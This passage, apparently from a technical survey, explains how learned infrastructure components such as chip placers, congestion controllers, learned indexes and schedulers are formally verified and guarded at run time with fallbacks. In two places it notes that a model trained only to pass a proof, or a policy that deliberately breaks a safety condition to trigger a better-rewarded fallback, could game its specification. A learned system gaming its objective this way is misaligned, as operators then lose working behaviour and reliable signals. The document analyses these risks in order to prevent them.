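Goldie and colleagues call AlphaChip fully open source and say that a second team at Google reproduced the published results. But Google released two components, including the one that calculates the proxy cost, only as compiled programs. Markov adds that Google has not released its annealing code, and that outsiders can't rule out that the released model was trained on circuits later used to test it. Goldie and colleagues say there is no evidence of this.

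Google's researchers say they asked Cheng's team more than ten times for the netlists behind its 2023 results and didn't get them. They also objected that the designs used 45- and 12-nanometre technologies, while Google works at 7 nanometres and below, where wires cause congestion sooner. For the retest, Cheng's team published its data and scripts and added designs in a 7-nanometre technology that universities use for research. Other researchers have since reproduced the team's annealing results.

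Cheng and colleagues list each of Google's criticisms and mark the remaining gap as "None". That is too generous to their own work, because they still used half as many graphics processors as Google, and public designs may not represent TPU blocks. Their main comparison also leaves out DREAMPlace, a newer program Google now recommends for placing standard cells, because they wanted to test the claims of the 2021 paper. The retest is therefore good evidence that the published method doesn't beat older ones on public designs, but weaker evidence about what Google's engineers can do with it today.

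As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no published outside reproduction of Google's claims. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) proposes learning the reward from experts' layouts, partly because layout quality depends on many factors. Google could settle much of the argument by letting outside engineers repeat the blind study on Google's own chip blocks under a confidentiality agreement. The study would need to include annealing and give every method equal computing time.

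## Written specifications and formal verification

Replay, trials and blind studies only sample a component's behaviour, while the equivalence checkers that chip designers use prove properties that hold for every input. Researchers can now produce such proofs for some neural networks.

A specification is a precise statement of what a component must or must not do. For a neural network N, it usually consists of a condition P on the input and a condition Q on the output. The network meets the specification when P(x) implies Q(N(x)) for every input x. Jin, Liao and colleagues (2024) point out in *AutoSpec* that current tools are efficient when both conditions are ranges, such as "if the queue holds 0 to 1,000 requests, add 0 to 5 servers".

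Formal verification means proving mathematically that a component meets its specification on every input in a stated range. A verifier is a program that searches for such a proof. It may find one, find a counterexample (an input on which the component violates the specification), or run out of time without finding either.

### A proof by hand

Suppose a tiny network decides how many servers to add to a web service. Its input x is the length of the request queue in hundreds, and its output y is the number of servers to add. It has two ReLU units, which pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero:

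- h₁ = max(0, x)
- h₂ = max(0, x − 4)
- y = h₁ − h₂

The specification is that for any x from 0 to 10, y must be between 0 and 5.

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, pushes the whole input range through the network at once. The first unit gives h₁ between 0 and 10. For the second, x − 4 runs from −4 to 6, so h₂ is between 0 and 6. The lower bound on y is then 0 − 6 = −6 and the upper bound is 10 − 0 = 10. Both bounds are too loose for the proof to succeed.

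The network never actually breaks the specification. The upper bound of 10 combines h₁ = 10, which requires x = 10, with h₂ = 0, which requires x to be 4 or less. A verifier can rule out this impossible combination by treating the two states of the second unit as separate cases:

- If x is between 0 and 4, h₂ is 0 and y = x, so y is between 0 and 4.
- If x is between 4 and 10, both units pass their input through, so y = x − (x − 4) = 4.

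Both cases satisfy the specification, which completes the proof. The first unit needs no split because x is never negative.

The verifier could also keep the plain intervals and cut the input range into smaller pieces. For x between 9 and 10, h₁ is between 9 and 10 and h₂ is between 5 and 6, so y is between 3 and 5. Seven pieces are enough here, one from 0 to 4 and six of width 1. But if a network had ten input features, each cut into seven pieces, the verifier would have to check about 282 million combinations.

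Splitting on units can also require a lot of computation, because each undecided unit may double the number of cases. Twenty undecided units give about a million cases. Orca, the learned congestion controller, has 512 hidden units, which could give more than 10¹⁵⁴ cases if all were undecided.

No known method avoids this growth for every network. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of test problems that turns 3-SAT logic puzzles into ReLU networks with one hidden layer. An input that breaks the specification is a solution to the puzzle. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, which no known algorithm can do.

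Tighter bounds reduce the number of splits. A verifier can bound an undecided unit between two straight lines instead of using a plain interval. In the example, h₂ is never more than 0.6x and never less than s(x − 4), where s can be any slope from 0 to 1. The upper line means that y is at least x − 0.6x = 0.4x, which is never negative. The lower line means that y is at most x − s(x − 4). The resulting upper limit on y is 10 with s = 0 but 4 with s = 1, which proves the specification without any split. α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2026 competition, searches for good slopes automatically and splits only where the bounds are still too loose.

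### Properties of infrastructure models

Most specifications for infrastructure models express one of four properties:

| Property | Example |
|---|---|
| Error bound | For every key from 7,000 to 7,010, a learned index predicts a position from 400 to 601 |
| Monotonicity | A query for customers aged 20 to 40 never gets a lower row estimate than one for ages 25 to 35 |
| Stability under noise | A 5% error in the measured delay changes the sending limit by at most 1% |
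| Forbidden action | If delays have been high for several steps, the sender does not raise its limit |

An error bound proved for a whole range of keys also covers keys that aren't stored. A verifier would therefore have rejected the learned index that lost records from a range query because of a bad prediction for the absent key 7,005. It could also have reported that key as a counterexample.

Checking monotonicity requires comparing two runs of the same network. The verifier joins two copies, gives one the wider query and the other the narrower one, and tries to prove that the first output minus the second is never negative. The estimator whose estimated row count rose when researchers narrowed a query would fail this check. Until 2026, the competition's specification language had no way to refer to one network twice, so checking such a property meant building both copies into one larger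 network.

A useless component can have all these properties except the error bound. An estimator that returns 1,000 for every query is monotonic, since a wider query never gets a lower estimate than a narrower one. A sender that never changes its limit is stable and never takes the forbidden action. If training rewarded only passing the proof, this kind of specification gaming would be an easy way to succeed, so engineers still have to measure performance separately.

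### The NN4Sys benchmark

The annual verification competition is the best public measure of how well verifiers handle such models. Its organisers run every verifier on rented machines of equal cost. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, which discourages guessing. One of its benchmarks, NN4Sys, has included infrastructure models since 2021.

In 2026 NN4Sys held eleven networks, with between 33,000 and 37 million parameters: two learned indexes, four cardinality estimators and five models that choose the quality of streamed video (adaptive bitrate). These appeared in 194 problems, each of which paired a network with a specification. For the indexes, the specifications were error bounds. For the other models, they also included monotonicity. Ladner and colleagues report these results:

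| Verifier | Specifications proved, out of 194 |
|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 194 |
| Vibecheck | 184 |
| PyRAT | 163 |
| NeuralSAT | 121 |
| n2v | 37 |
| NNV | 31 |
| SuperSimple | 26 |
| nnenum | 22 |
| Agate | 0 |

α,β-CROWN needed less than ten seconds for most of the problems and 75 seconds for one of the hardest, on which NeuralSAT took 148. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, adjusts the slopes of its bounds but never splits into cases. Its low count suggests that most of the problems need more than good slopes, although some of its failures may have other causes.

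α,β-CROWN's perfect score on NN4Sys is limited evidence of its ability. Its team proposed the benchmark with researchers at Northeastern University, so the problems may suit its methods. All 194 specifications were also true, so a program that always answered "proved" would have earned the same score. NN4Sys therefore doesn't test whether a verifier can detect a faulty infrastructure model.

The benchmark's learned indexes also differ from the original design. Kraska's index uses a first model's prediction to choose one of many small models in a second layer. Verifiers handle that selection step badly or not at all, so the benchmark uses one larger network instead. The proof therefore applies to a network that a database engineer would have little reason to use. An engineer could instead verify each small model on the keys it receives, but would also have to prove that the first model sends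 the right keys to it.

*The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) and *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) list only learned indexes and cardinality estimators in the benchmark. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) adds video-bitrate models. Eight teams submitted verifiers in 2025, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and eleven did so in 2026. Vibecheck, which came second overall in 2026, was written largely by an AI coding agent, Claude Code, which its developers used for two months.

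Verifiers have bugs too. In the main part of the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 verifiers gave at least one wrong answer or failed to back up a claimed counterexample. Agate made 955 such errors because of a late bug in the code that outputs counterexamples. NeuralSAT made 94, and α,β-CROWN made one, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples. Vibecheck made none.

The label "proved" can also cover weaker results. SobolBox, which did not enter NN4Sys, samples many inputs and reports success if the sampled outputs stay within the limits. Its developer acknowledges that this isn't a sound proof. NNV and n2v include a method for large networks that gives only a probabilistic guarantee. An auditor therefore needs to know which verifier and method produced a result, and should ideally repeat it with a second verifier. The competition's organisers want verifiers to eventually output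 proofs that a separate program can check step by step.

### Decisions over several steps

The NN4Sys specifications concern single predictions, but a network controller makes a long series of decisions, which can go wrong as a whole even when each decision looks reasonable. Jin and colleagues quote a specification that a video-bitrate model "should eventually avoid selecting the lowest resolution" if video arrives faster than it plays. A model would violate this by staying at the lowest resolution forever, but not by selecting it once.

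This specification comes from whiRL, a tool that Eliyahu and colleagues introduced in 2021 to verify learned controllers over several steps. To check eight decisions in a row, whiRL connects eight copies of the network. Such controllers usually take a short history of measurements as input, so between one copy and the next, the oldest measurement drops out and a new one comes in, within limits the engineer sets. The verifier then searches for a series of allowed measurements that leads to a bad state. For "eventually" properties, it searches for a loop in which the controller returns to an earlier state without having done what it should, because the controller could repeat such a loop forever.

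Eliyahu and colleagues applied whiRL to Pensieve, the learned video policy, and to models for congestion control and job scheduling. Jin and colleagues cite one finding from this work, that a learned congestion controller may reduce its sending rate even when network conditions are good. An engineer can replay such a counterexample, so it is useful even if no proof follows.

Verification takes more computation as the number of steps grows. If 20 units are undecided at each step, 160 are undecided over eight steps, and the worst-case number of cases rises from about a million to more than 10⁴⁸. Even then, ruling out a bad series of eight decisions doesn't rule out a bad series of nine. To cover runs of any length, the verifier has to find a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. For the small server network, "y is between 0 and 5" is enough, but a controller with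 memory may need a much more complicated condition.

### Training until the proof holds

A counterexample from whiRL shows that a controller is faulty but doesn't repair it. Ouroboros, a system from 2023, trains a network, tries to verify it, and uses any failure to guide the next round of training. Suppose a retrained version of the server network adds 5.5 servers when x = 10. The verifier would return x = 10 as a counterexample, and the next round would penalise any answer above 5 there. The process stops once the verifier has proved the whole specification. Ouroboros produced verified networks for five applications.

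The loop may take a long time or never finish, because fixing the network's behavior on one input can break it on another. *C3* (Yang, Saxena and colleagues, 2024) adds that a pass-or-fail result gives training little guidance, since there are many more ways to fail a specification than to pass it. Its method, later renamed *Canopy*, measures how close a network is to provably meeting the specification and includes that measure in the training reward.

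Canopy starts from Orca, in which a model adjusts the window set by CUBIC. The window is the amount of data a sender may have in transit. Yang and colleagues found that random noise of up to 5% in the measured delay sometimes made Orca keep the window small even though the link had room. On another test connection, Orca kept the window small without added noise. CUBIC set a window above 100 to use the free capacity, but Orca repeatedly cut it to below 50.

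Two specifications limit how a sender may change its window. The first forbids enlarging the window when recent delays have all been in the top quarter of their range, and shrinking it when they have all been in the bottom quarter. The second requires that noise of up to 5% in the measured delay change the window by no more than 1%.

At each training step, Canopy divides the range of delays into five pieces and uses interval bound propagation to bound the resulting change in the window. The reward is the share of the output interval that the specification allows. For example, if the window must not grow and the computed change lies between −30 and +10, three quarters of the interval is acceptable and the reward is 0.75. Training weights this reward at 25% and network performance at 75%. The performance term matters because a sender that never changed its window would get a perfect score from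 the verifier.

To evaluate the trained controllers, Yang and colleagues cut the range into 50 pieces at every step and counted how many they could certify. They used 18 artificial network traces and four recorded ones. The ranges below are for average results on different types of trace:

| Specification | Canopy: share of pieces certified | Orca: share of pieces certified |
|---|---|---|
| Do not enlarge the window when delays are high | 54–69% | 24–44% |
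| Do not shrink the window when delays are low | 67–75% | 14–43% |

For the noise specification, Canopy certified all 50 pieces on 44–70% of steps, while Orca did so on fewer than 5%.

Between a quarter and almost half of the pieces in the table remain uncertified for Canopy. Yang and colleagues concede that their method won't necessarily produce a controller that provably meets a specification on all inputs. Each certificate also covers only changes in delay, with throughput, packet loss and the other features fixed at their measured values. The same delays combined with a different loss rate would need a new certificate.

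The comparison with Orca is also somewhat unfair. Interval bounds can be far too loose, as they were for the server network, so an uncertified piece may be harmless. Canopy's training, unlike Orca's, favours networks on which these bounds are tight. Part of the gap may therefore come from how easy the networks are to analyse.

Measured delays, which don't have this problem, also improved. The version of Canopy trained on the first specification had 95th-percentile delays 7–38% lower than Orca's on links with small buffers and 29–78% lower on links with large buffers, while using a comparable amount of the available capacity. This is good evidence that the specification helps training even where the proof is incomplete.

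### Who writes the specification

A proof is useful only to the extent that its specification describes the right behaviour. For example, a rule that a sender must not enlarge its window when delays are high prevents long queues if all senders follow it. But if a competing sender keeps the queue full, a sender that obeys the rule can never regain its share of the link, and the verifier would still certify this behaviour as correct.

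Experts have written most specifications for infrastructure models, including those for database indexes, memory allocators, job schedulers and video streaming. Jin and colleagues argue that hand-written specifications take a lot of effort, leave most possible inputs uncovered, and can be ambiguous, too broad or wrong in unusual cases. Their AutoSpec system generates specifications from data.

AutoSpec trains a decision tree, which repeatedly splits examples by whether a feature is above or below some value. Each path through the tree ends in a group of examples with similar outputs. The path gives a rule's input ranges, and the outputs in the group give its output range. A video service might get the rule "if capacity is between 3 and 4 megabits a second and 10 to 20 seconds of video are waiting, choose medium or high quality". A verifier can then check whether a network always follows the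 rule.

Jin and colleagues evaluated the rules on separate data with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of covered examples that obey the rules) and recall (how many examples the rules cover). AutoSpec's F1 score was up to 53% higher than that of hand-written specifications. However, this measure favours rules for common situations. An expert's single rule for a rare emergency has low recall, even if it is the most important rule.

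AutoSpec also gives a statistical guarantee for each rule's accuracy. With N examples and an allowed error probability δ, it subtracts √(ln(1/δ) / 2N) from the accuracy measured in the data. For 50,000 examples and δ = 5%, the deduction is 0.547 percentage points, so a rule with 97% accuracy in the data gets a guarantee of about 96.45%.

This guarantee is weaker than it appears, because examples that a rule doesn't cover count as correct. Suppose a rule covers 100 of the 50,000 examples and is wrong on 50 of those 100. Its accuracy is 99.9%, and the guarantee is about 99.35%, even though the rule is wrong half the time it applies. The formula also assumes that someone chose the rule before looking at the data, but AutoSpec applies the formula to the same data from which it derived the rule. An engineer could fix both problems by using fresh examples and counting only those that the rule covers.

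Generated rules are also limited by the data used to produce them. If the training records contain no seasonal peak, AutoSpec has no examples for writing a rule about one. If the records come from an old policy that handles a certain case badly, the rule will require the same bad decision. Generated specifications are more convincing for cardinality estimation, where the database can find the correct answer by counting, than for controllers, whose best action is often unknown.

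Verification researchers reasonably reply to the general complaint about specifications that an expert can rule out one particular disaster without describing everything a good scheduler does, and that ordinary software has incomplete specifications too. Specifications are also easier to write for infrastructure than for many other uses of neural networks. For example, the rule that a wider query must not return fewer rows is precise and holds for every database, but nobody can define a picture of a cat that precisely.

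### What the proof leaves out

A proof about several steps depends on a model of the surrounding system. If the model lets delay jump from zero to its maximum in one step, the verifier may report failures that no real network could cause. If it allows changes of only 10% per step, the verifier will miss what happens when traffic suddenly moves to a longer route. An engineer who is unsure can choose the looser model, because any proof will still hold on the real network, but proofs are harder to get and more counterexamples are false alarms. A run-time monitor can check the assumption in service by reporting any change larger than the model allowed.

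Most verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, while computers round. A common 32-bit format can represent only every sixteenth whole number near 200 million. If a learned index with 200 million records stores its prediction in this format, the final rounding alone can shift the predicted position by up to eight. A proved error bound of 100 would then be too small. Adding a margin to the bound solves this if someone has worked out the maximum total rounding error.

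Rounding also affects the competition between verifiers. Earlier rules allowed counterexamples that exceeded the specification's limits by a tiny amount. Two verifiers could therefore give opposite answers and both be right, one by proving the original specification and the other by finding a counterexample to a slightly looser version. Since 2026, counterexamples have had to satisfy the original input limits exactly, and the organisers have computed their outputs with one fixed version of the software. Ladner and colleagues admit that answers very close to a limit may still depend on which software runs the network.

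The program that runs the network can also contain ordinary bugs. *NeuroCodeBench* (Manino, Menezes and colleagues, 2023) tested tools that check this code, using 32 networks written in C and 607 specifications. The tools struggled, especially with mathematical functions and larger networks. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that such tools are still limited to considerably smaller networks than verifiers based on exact arithmetic. Even a complete check of the network's code wouldn't have prevented the Cloudflare outage, which began with a bad feature file.

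Retraining changes the weights, so the old proof no longer applies. A model like the one in Borg stays frozen between releases, so engineers could run the verifier as part of each release test, at about a minute per hard specification. This is much less practical for YouTube's HALP, which keeps learning in service. A proof can also stop applying while the weights stay the same, for example when new records shift the positions for which a verifier proved an error bound.

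Engineers can sometimes get a guarantee that still holds after retraining by restricting the network's output instead of analysing the network. Orca's model outputs a number a between −1 and 1, and Orca multiplies CUBIC's window by 2²ᵃ. The resulting window is always between a quarter of CUBIC's and four times it, whatever the model's weights are. The server network could have a similar cap of five. Verification is more valuable for properties that a simple cap can't enforce, such as monotonicity or the absence of a harmful loop.

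The difficulty of verifying a model seems to depend more on the number of undecided units within the input range than on the number of parameters. In 2026 α,β-CROWN proved all 18 specifications for an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but it solved only 38 of 60 problems on a set of much smaller image classifiers, which the organisers had chosen partly for their difficulty. Many infrastructure models are small because they have to run quickly, which makes them good candidates for verification.

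The competition's transformers, which share the basic design of language models, had only two or three layers because their developers had shrunk them to make verification feasible. LMTE, the traffic controller built on a language model, is probably well beyond what current verifiers can handle, so engineers still have to rely on searches such as LENS.

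## Runtime guardrails and fallbacks

A proof made before deployment can stop applying, so operators may also check a learned component while it runs. A guardrail is a run-time check on a property of the component's inputs, outputs or effects, paired with an action that the system takes if the property doesn't hold. Often the system switches to a fallback, which is a trusted, simpler policy such as the heuristic that the model replaced.

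### Six properties and four actions

Saxena and colleagues propose a general scheme of guardrails for operating-system kernels. A developer would write each guardrail in a few lines, and a compiler would turn it into a monitor that runs inside the kernel. The scheme has six properties:

| Property | What the guardrail examines | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar inputs | Inputs | The range and quartiles of each feature match the training data |
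| Stability under noise | Outputs | A small error in a measured delay doesn't change the sending rate much |
| Legal outputs | Outputs | A memory allocator never assigns more memory than the machine has |
| Decision quality | Effects | A learned cache gets more hits than random eviction would |
| Overhead | Effects | Running the model takes less time than its decisions save |
| Fairness and liveness | Effects | No program that is ready to run waits more than 100 milliseconds |

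If a property fails, the system can take one or more of four actions. It can report the failure by logging the inputs and the system state, which suits early warnings such as a slow change in the workload. It can replace the model with a fallback. It can retrain the model on newer data, which happens offline and takes time. Or it can free resources by slowing or killing less important programs. Saxena and colleagues consider this last action drastic and would use it mainly where no fallback is feasible.

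Developers also choose whether the check runs on a timer or whenever the kernel calls a particular function. A check on every call could block an illegal output before it takes effect. The last three properties concern effects, so a guardrail can detect a failure only after some harm has occurred. These three would also make sense for a hand-written policy.

### The LinnOS guardrail

Saxena and colleagues demonstrated a guardrail for LinnOS, a model that predicts whether a read from a solid-state drive will be fast or slow. If the model predicts "slow", the system revokes the read and sends it to another drive with a copy of the data. Once a second, the guardrail checks the rate of false submits, which are reads that the model predicted would be fast but that turned out slow. If the rate exceeds 5%, the guardrail disables the model and the kernel returns to its default behaviour. In the demonstration,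 the average read delay fell after the guardrail disabled the model.

How many decisions pass before the guardrail acts depends on how the system averages the rate. Suppose a server handles 100,000 reads a second and false submits normally make up 1% of them, until the workload changes and the model gets worse:

| New rate of false submits | Averaging period | Most decisions before the guardrail acts | False submits among them |
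|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 second | 121,000 | 24,000 |
| 20% | 10 seconds | 311,000 | 62,000 |
| 6% | 10 seconds | 900,000 | 54,000 |
| 4.9% | either | no limit | 4,900 every second |

The first figure exceeds 100,000 because the change may come just before a check. If it comes 0.21 seconds before, the average for that second is still only 5%, so the model stays on until the next check.

A delay of one to three seconds is tolerable here because each false submit causes only one slow read. The same delay would be far too long for Narya, Azure's failure predictor, if a bad version began restarting healthy servers.

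Bad models can also pass this rule. It doesn't define what the 5% is a share of. If 3% of reads are slow and the system divides by all reads, a model that predicts every read will be fast has a rate of 3% and never triggers the guardrail. A model that predicts every read will be slow has no false submits, though it sends every read to another drive. Wrong "slow" predictions are harder to count because the system revokes those reads and can't measure how long they would have taken.

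The example also has no rule for turning the model back on. While the model is off, it makes no predictions, so operators can't use its false-submit rate to tell whether it has recovered. Running the model in shadow mode would provide that data.

### Guardrails already in Linux

Linux has a guardrail for schedulers loaded through sched_ext, whether learned or hand-written. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Extensible Scheduler Class*, the kernel restores its default scheduler and writes out debugging information if it detects an internal error or if a program that is ready to run stalls. If the loaded scheduler picks a processor that a program isn't allowed to use, the kernel just ignores the choice.

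A program can wait up to 30 seconds before the wait counts as a stall. Heo (2025) set this maximum in the kernel code, in *BPF extensible scheduler class*. A scheduler's developer can choose a shorter limit but not a longer one, as Heo explains in the patch that introduced the check. That maximum is 300 times the 100 milliseconds in the table of properties. The scheduler that caused an outage by wasting a fifth of the processor's time would not trigger this guardrail, because every program still runs occasionally.

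In *MorphSched* (2026), schedulers written by a language model remained stable on a real Linux kernel in 120 test configurations. This is good evidence about those schedulers but provides little evidence about the guardrail, which apparently was never triggered. The guardrail also covers only the loaded scheduler, not the program that writes and installs it. *Towards Agentic OS* (2025) describes a coding agent that needed full administrator rights to build a scheduler, could crash the system during testing and had no fallback.

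Since version 6.0, Linux has had a more general facility that loads hand-drawn diagrams of permitted event sequences and checks the kernel's behavior against them. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026) notes that this facility can respond to a violation only by printing a message or halting the machine. Neither response switches to a fallback. The paper's system, BPFence, compiles security rules into kernel monitors and distinguishes places where a monitor can block an action from places where it can only observe one, a distinction that a guardrail for a learned policy would also need.

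General guardrails for learned kernel policies are still being researched. The SIGOPS article on LDOS, by the wider team behind the scheme, lists run-time monitors among the unsolved problems.

### SOL on Azure servers

Microsoft's cloud runs many small management programs, called agents, on every server. Wang and colleagues counted 77 kinds and judged that 35% of them could benefit from learning. Their framework, SOL, divides a learning agent into a model, which makes predictions, and an actuator, which acts on them. The two run in separate loops, so the actuator can still act when a prediction is late. Each prediction has an expiry time.

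SOL requires developers to plan for four failure conditions: bad input data, an inaccurate model, late predictions, and harm to customers or the server from any cause. SmartOverclock, an agent that sets processor speed once a second, handles them as follows:

1. It discards readings outside the physically possible range.
2. It compares the reward from overclocking with the reward expected at normal speed. If the average difference over ten seconds is too low, SOL blocks the model's predictions and the processor runs at normal speed.
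3. If no valid prediction arrives for five seconds, the actuator returns to normal speed.
4. Whatever the model predicts, the actuator stops overclocking when the processor has little useful work to do.

The last check uses the 90th percentile of activity over 100 seconds, so overclocking stops only after a processor has been idle for about 90 seconds, and is allowed again after about ten busy seconds. Wasting some power for a minute and a half seems reasonable if it avoids slowing down a busy customer.

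Wang and colleagues deliberately caused failures on a test server. Besides SmartOverclock, they tested an agent that lends customers' idle processor cores to other work and another that moves less-used data to slower memory.

| Agent and failure | Without the safeguard | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Overclocking: 5% of readings invalid | Performance falls 17% | No loss |
| Overclocking: model always picks top speed for a disk-bound program | Power use rises 268% | Rises 18% |
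| Overclocking: prediction 30 seconds late | Power use rises 36% | Rises 3% |
| Core lending: misleading training data | 99th-percentile delay rises by up to 40% | Rises by well under 10% |
| Memory: workload that is hard to learn | Meets its target 66% of the time | 90% |

The misleading data in the core-lending test came from periods when customers were using all their cores. The safeguard discards this data because it can't show how many more cores customers wanted, which leads a model trained on it to underestimate demand.

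The memory test shows why an agent needs more than one check. Used alone, the check on effects quickly corrected brief problems but took several minutes to fix one caused by a model that stayed inaccurate. The check on the model's accuracy prevented that problem.

These results are good evidence that the safeguards work against failures their designers expected, but not that they work against unexpected ones. The invalid readings in the overclocking test were all outside the possible range, so a counter that always read half the true value would probably have gone undetected. The tests also used a single server, on the grounds that agents on different servers are independent, but a faulty update could reach thousands of servers at once.

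SOL handles recovery better than the LinnOS example. A model keeps learning and predicting while SOL blocks its predictions, so SOL can detect when it is accurate again. Saxena and colleagues object that SOL ties each check to a single agent, so it can't express a goal that several agents affect, such as fair scheduling. They also find that it leaves too much work to developers. The size of the core-lending agent partly counters this second objection, since it took 1,990 lines of code with all the safeguards, compared with 1,900 for an earlier version without the full set.

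### Limits built into the design: Orca and HALP

Orca and HALP restrict the model before anything goes wrong. Orca's model can scale CUBIC's window up or down by at most a factor of four, and only at intervals. Between these adjustments, CUBIC responds to the network by itself, which makes Orca more predictable and means the model runs less often.

However, Orca does not check whether the model is performing well. Each of the repeated cuts that Yang and colleagues recorded, from above 100 to below 50, could be little more than a halving, which is well within the permitted range. Cuts can also compound if CUBIC continues from each reduced window. Three consecutive cuts to a quarter would shrink a window of 128 to 2, unless CUBIC enlarged it in between. An engineer could add a guardrail that sets the factor to one when delays are low and the model keeps shrinking the window. CUBIC could take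 over immediately because it is already running.

In YouTube's HALP, the model chooses only among four items from the end of the LRU queue. Song and colleagues write that this heuristic step sets a lower limit on decision quality, and the limit can be estimated.

After each eviction, HALP moves the three spared items to the front of the queue. With the new item, that makes four additions to the front, so every other item moves back four places, compared with one under plain LRU. If all items are the same size and the cache holds a million of them, an item can't reach the back of the queue, where it could be evicted, until users have requested about 250,000 other items. So even if the model always made the worst choice, YouTube would get at least as many hits as it would from an LRU cache a quarter of the size. This guarantee is much weaker than never doing worse than an LRU cache of the same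 size.

In practice HALP stays far from this limit. In simulations on recorded traffic, it beat LRU, FIFO and ARC on 92.6% of traces and did worse than the best of them on only 0.4%. On live traffic, the change in the delay before a disk returned its first byte ranged from −13% to +5% across locations and averaged −3.8%. The increases probably occurred because HALP is designed to reduce missed bytes, which can mean missing more small requests.

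As a further guardrail, YouTube still runs the old policy on one percent of machines, and its monitoring system alerts engineers if the machines running HALP do worse. If the workload becomes harder for every policy, a fixed threshold such as LinnOS's 5% may disable a model that is still better than its fallback, whereas YouTube's comparison would not trigger an alert.

### Training wheels

A reinforcement learning policy trained on a live system has to try bad actions to learn that they are bad. In *AWARE*, Qiu, Mao and colleagues found that a learned autoscaler missed its service targets 56 times as often as a rule-based one during its first 100 training episodes, and still ten times as often in episodes 301 to 400. AWARE has a standard autoscaler guide the model until the model earns equally good rewards, which reduced these failures during training by a factor of 16.9.

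Mao, Schwarzkopf and colleagues, in *Towards Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in Computer Systems*, let the model learn freely within a safe region. Their simulated load balancer sends requests to ten servers and decides how long to wait before sending a second copy of a slow request. The system counts as safe while no server has more than 100 requests queued. If a queue exceeds that limit, a fallback sends each request to the server with the shortest queue until the backlog clears.

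The researchers changed the workload abruptly three times. Each time, the model soon made a queue exceed 100, and the fallback took over. While the model adapted, the longest queue stayed below 300 and response times stayed below 100 milliseconds. Without the fallback, the same changes made the system collapse.

Training also penalizes the model for every moment the fallback is active. Without this penalty, the model would learn a form of specification gaming. It would violate the safety condition to trigger the fallback, because early in training the fallback earns better rewards than the model's own near-random choices.

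The fallback has to recover from whatever state the model leaves behind. A fallback that sends requests to the shortest queue eventually recovers, provided the servers can handle the total load. Mao and colleagues' claim that the model with training wheels never performs worse than the fallback is too strong, because the fallback takes over only after a queue has passed 100, and the queue might not have grown that long if the fallback had been in charge from the start.

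*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) describes a similar arrangement as the leading proposal for learned control of mobile networks. Engineers verify the fallback and the condition for switching to it, which are both small, but not the learned policy. The policy can therefore be much too large for current verifiers.

### What a safety net costs

To measure how well an algorithm uses predictions, theorists take the quantity it tries to minimize, such as cache misses, and divide its total by the lowest total possible with full knowledge of the future. Consistency is the worst value of this ratio when the prediction is right, and robustness is the worst value for any prediction. Lower is better for both, and 1 is perfect.

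The usual example is the rent-or-buy problem, in which a skier must decide whether to rent skis each day or buy them, without knowing how long the season will last. An idle server presents the same problem. Keeping it on uses 1 unit of energy a minute, like renting. Switching it off and restarting it later uses 10 units in total, like buying. It is best to leave the server on if the next job arrives within ten minutes, and to switch it off immediately otherwise.

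A simple rule that needs no prediction is to wait ten minutes and then switch off. In the worst case this uses 10 + 10 = 20 units when 10 would have been enough, so it never uses more than twice the minimum.

Suppose a model predicts whether the gap will be longer than ten minutes. If the operator always follows the prediction, the server uses the fewest possible units when the model is right. But if the model predicts a short gap and no job comes for 1,000 minutes, the server uses 1,000 units instead of 10.

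A trust parameter λ, between 0 and 1, gives a compromise, with lower values meaning more trust. If the model predicts a long gap, the operator switches the server off after 10λ minutes. If it predicts a short one, the operator waits 10/λ minutes. With λ = 0.5, the possible outcomes are:

- The model correctly predicts a long gap. The server waits five minutes and switches off, which costs 15 units instead of 10, a ratio of 1.5.
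- The model correctly predicts a short gap. The server stays on, which is the best choice, so the ratio is 1.
- The model wrongly predicts a long gap. At worst, a job arrives just after the server has switched off at five minutes. The cost is 15 instead of 5, a ratio of 3.
- The model wrongly predicts a short gap. At worst, the server waits 20 minutes and then switches off, which costs 30 instead of 10, again a ratio of 3.

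The consistency is therefore 1.5 and the robustness 3. In general they are 1 + λ and 1 + 1/λ:

| λ | Consistency | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ignore the model) | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 11 |
| 0 (trust it completely) | 1 | no limit |

How far to trust the model depends on how often it is wrong. If every gap were the worst case of its kind, λ = 0.5 would beat the simple rule as long as fewer than a third of predictions were wrong, and λ = 0.1 would beat it as long as fewer than one in eleven were. Real gaps are rarely that bad, so these limits are conservative.

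Unlike the parameter, which is fixed, a guardrail responds to the model's past performance. The LinnOS guardrail in effect relies on the model completely until the error rate passes 5% and then stops using it.

A safety net doesn't always reduce performance. Mao and colleagues prove that if the best policy never enters an unsafe state, forbidding those states doesn't change which policy is best. But a limit that is too strict can exclude the best policy. For example, if the best load-balancing policy sometimes lets a queue of very small requests grow to 120, a limit of 100 rules it out.

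### Objections and replies

Saxena and colleagues acknowledge that fixing one guardrail violation may cause another, so that the system switches back and forth. Two of their own properties, stability and limited overhead, could conflict in this way. In slides, they suggest testing stability by running the model on slightly altered inputs every time the kernel calls it. This at least doubles the computation, which may exceed the overhead limit. If it does, a second guardrail turns the model off, the overhead disappears, and any rule that re-enables the model starts the cycle again. Engineers can reduce such switching by setting a minimum time between changes, as in pMVX, or by requiring a much better score to turn a model on than to keep it on, but they still have to test the guardrails together.

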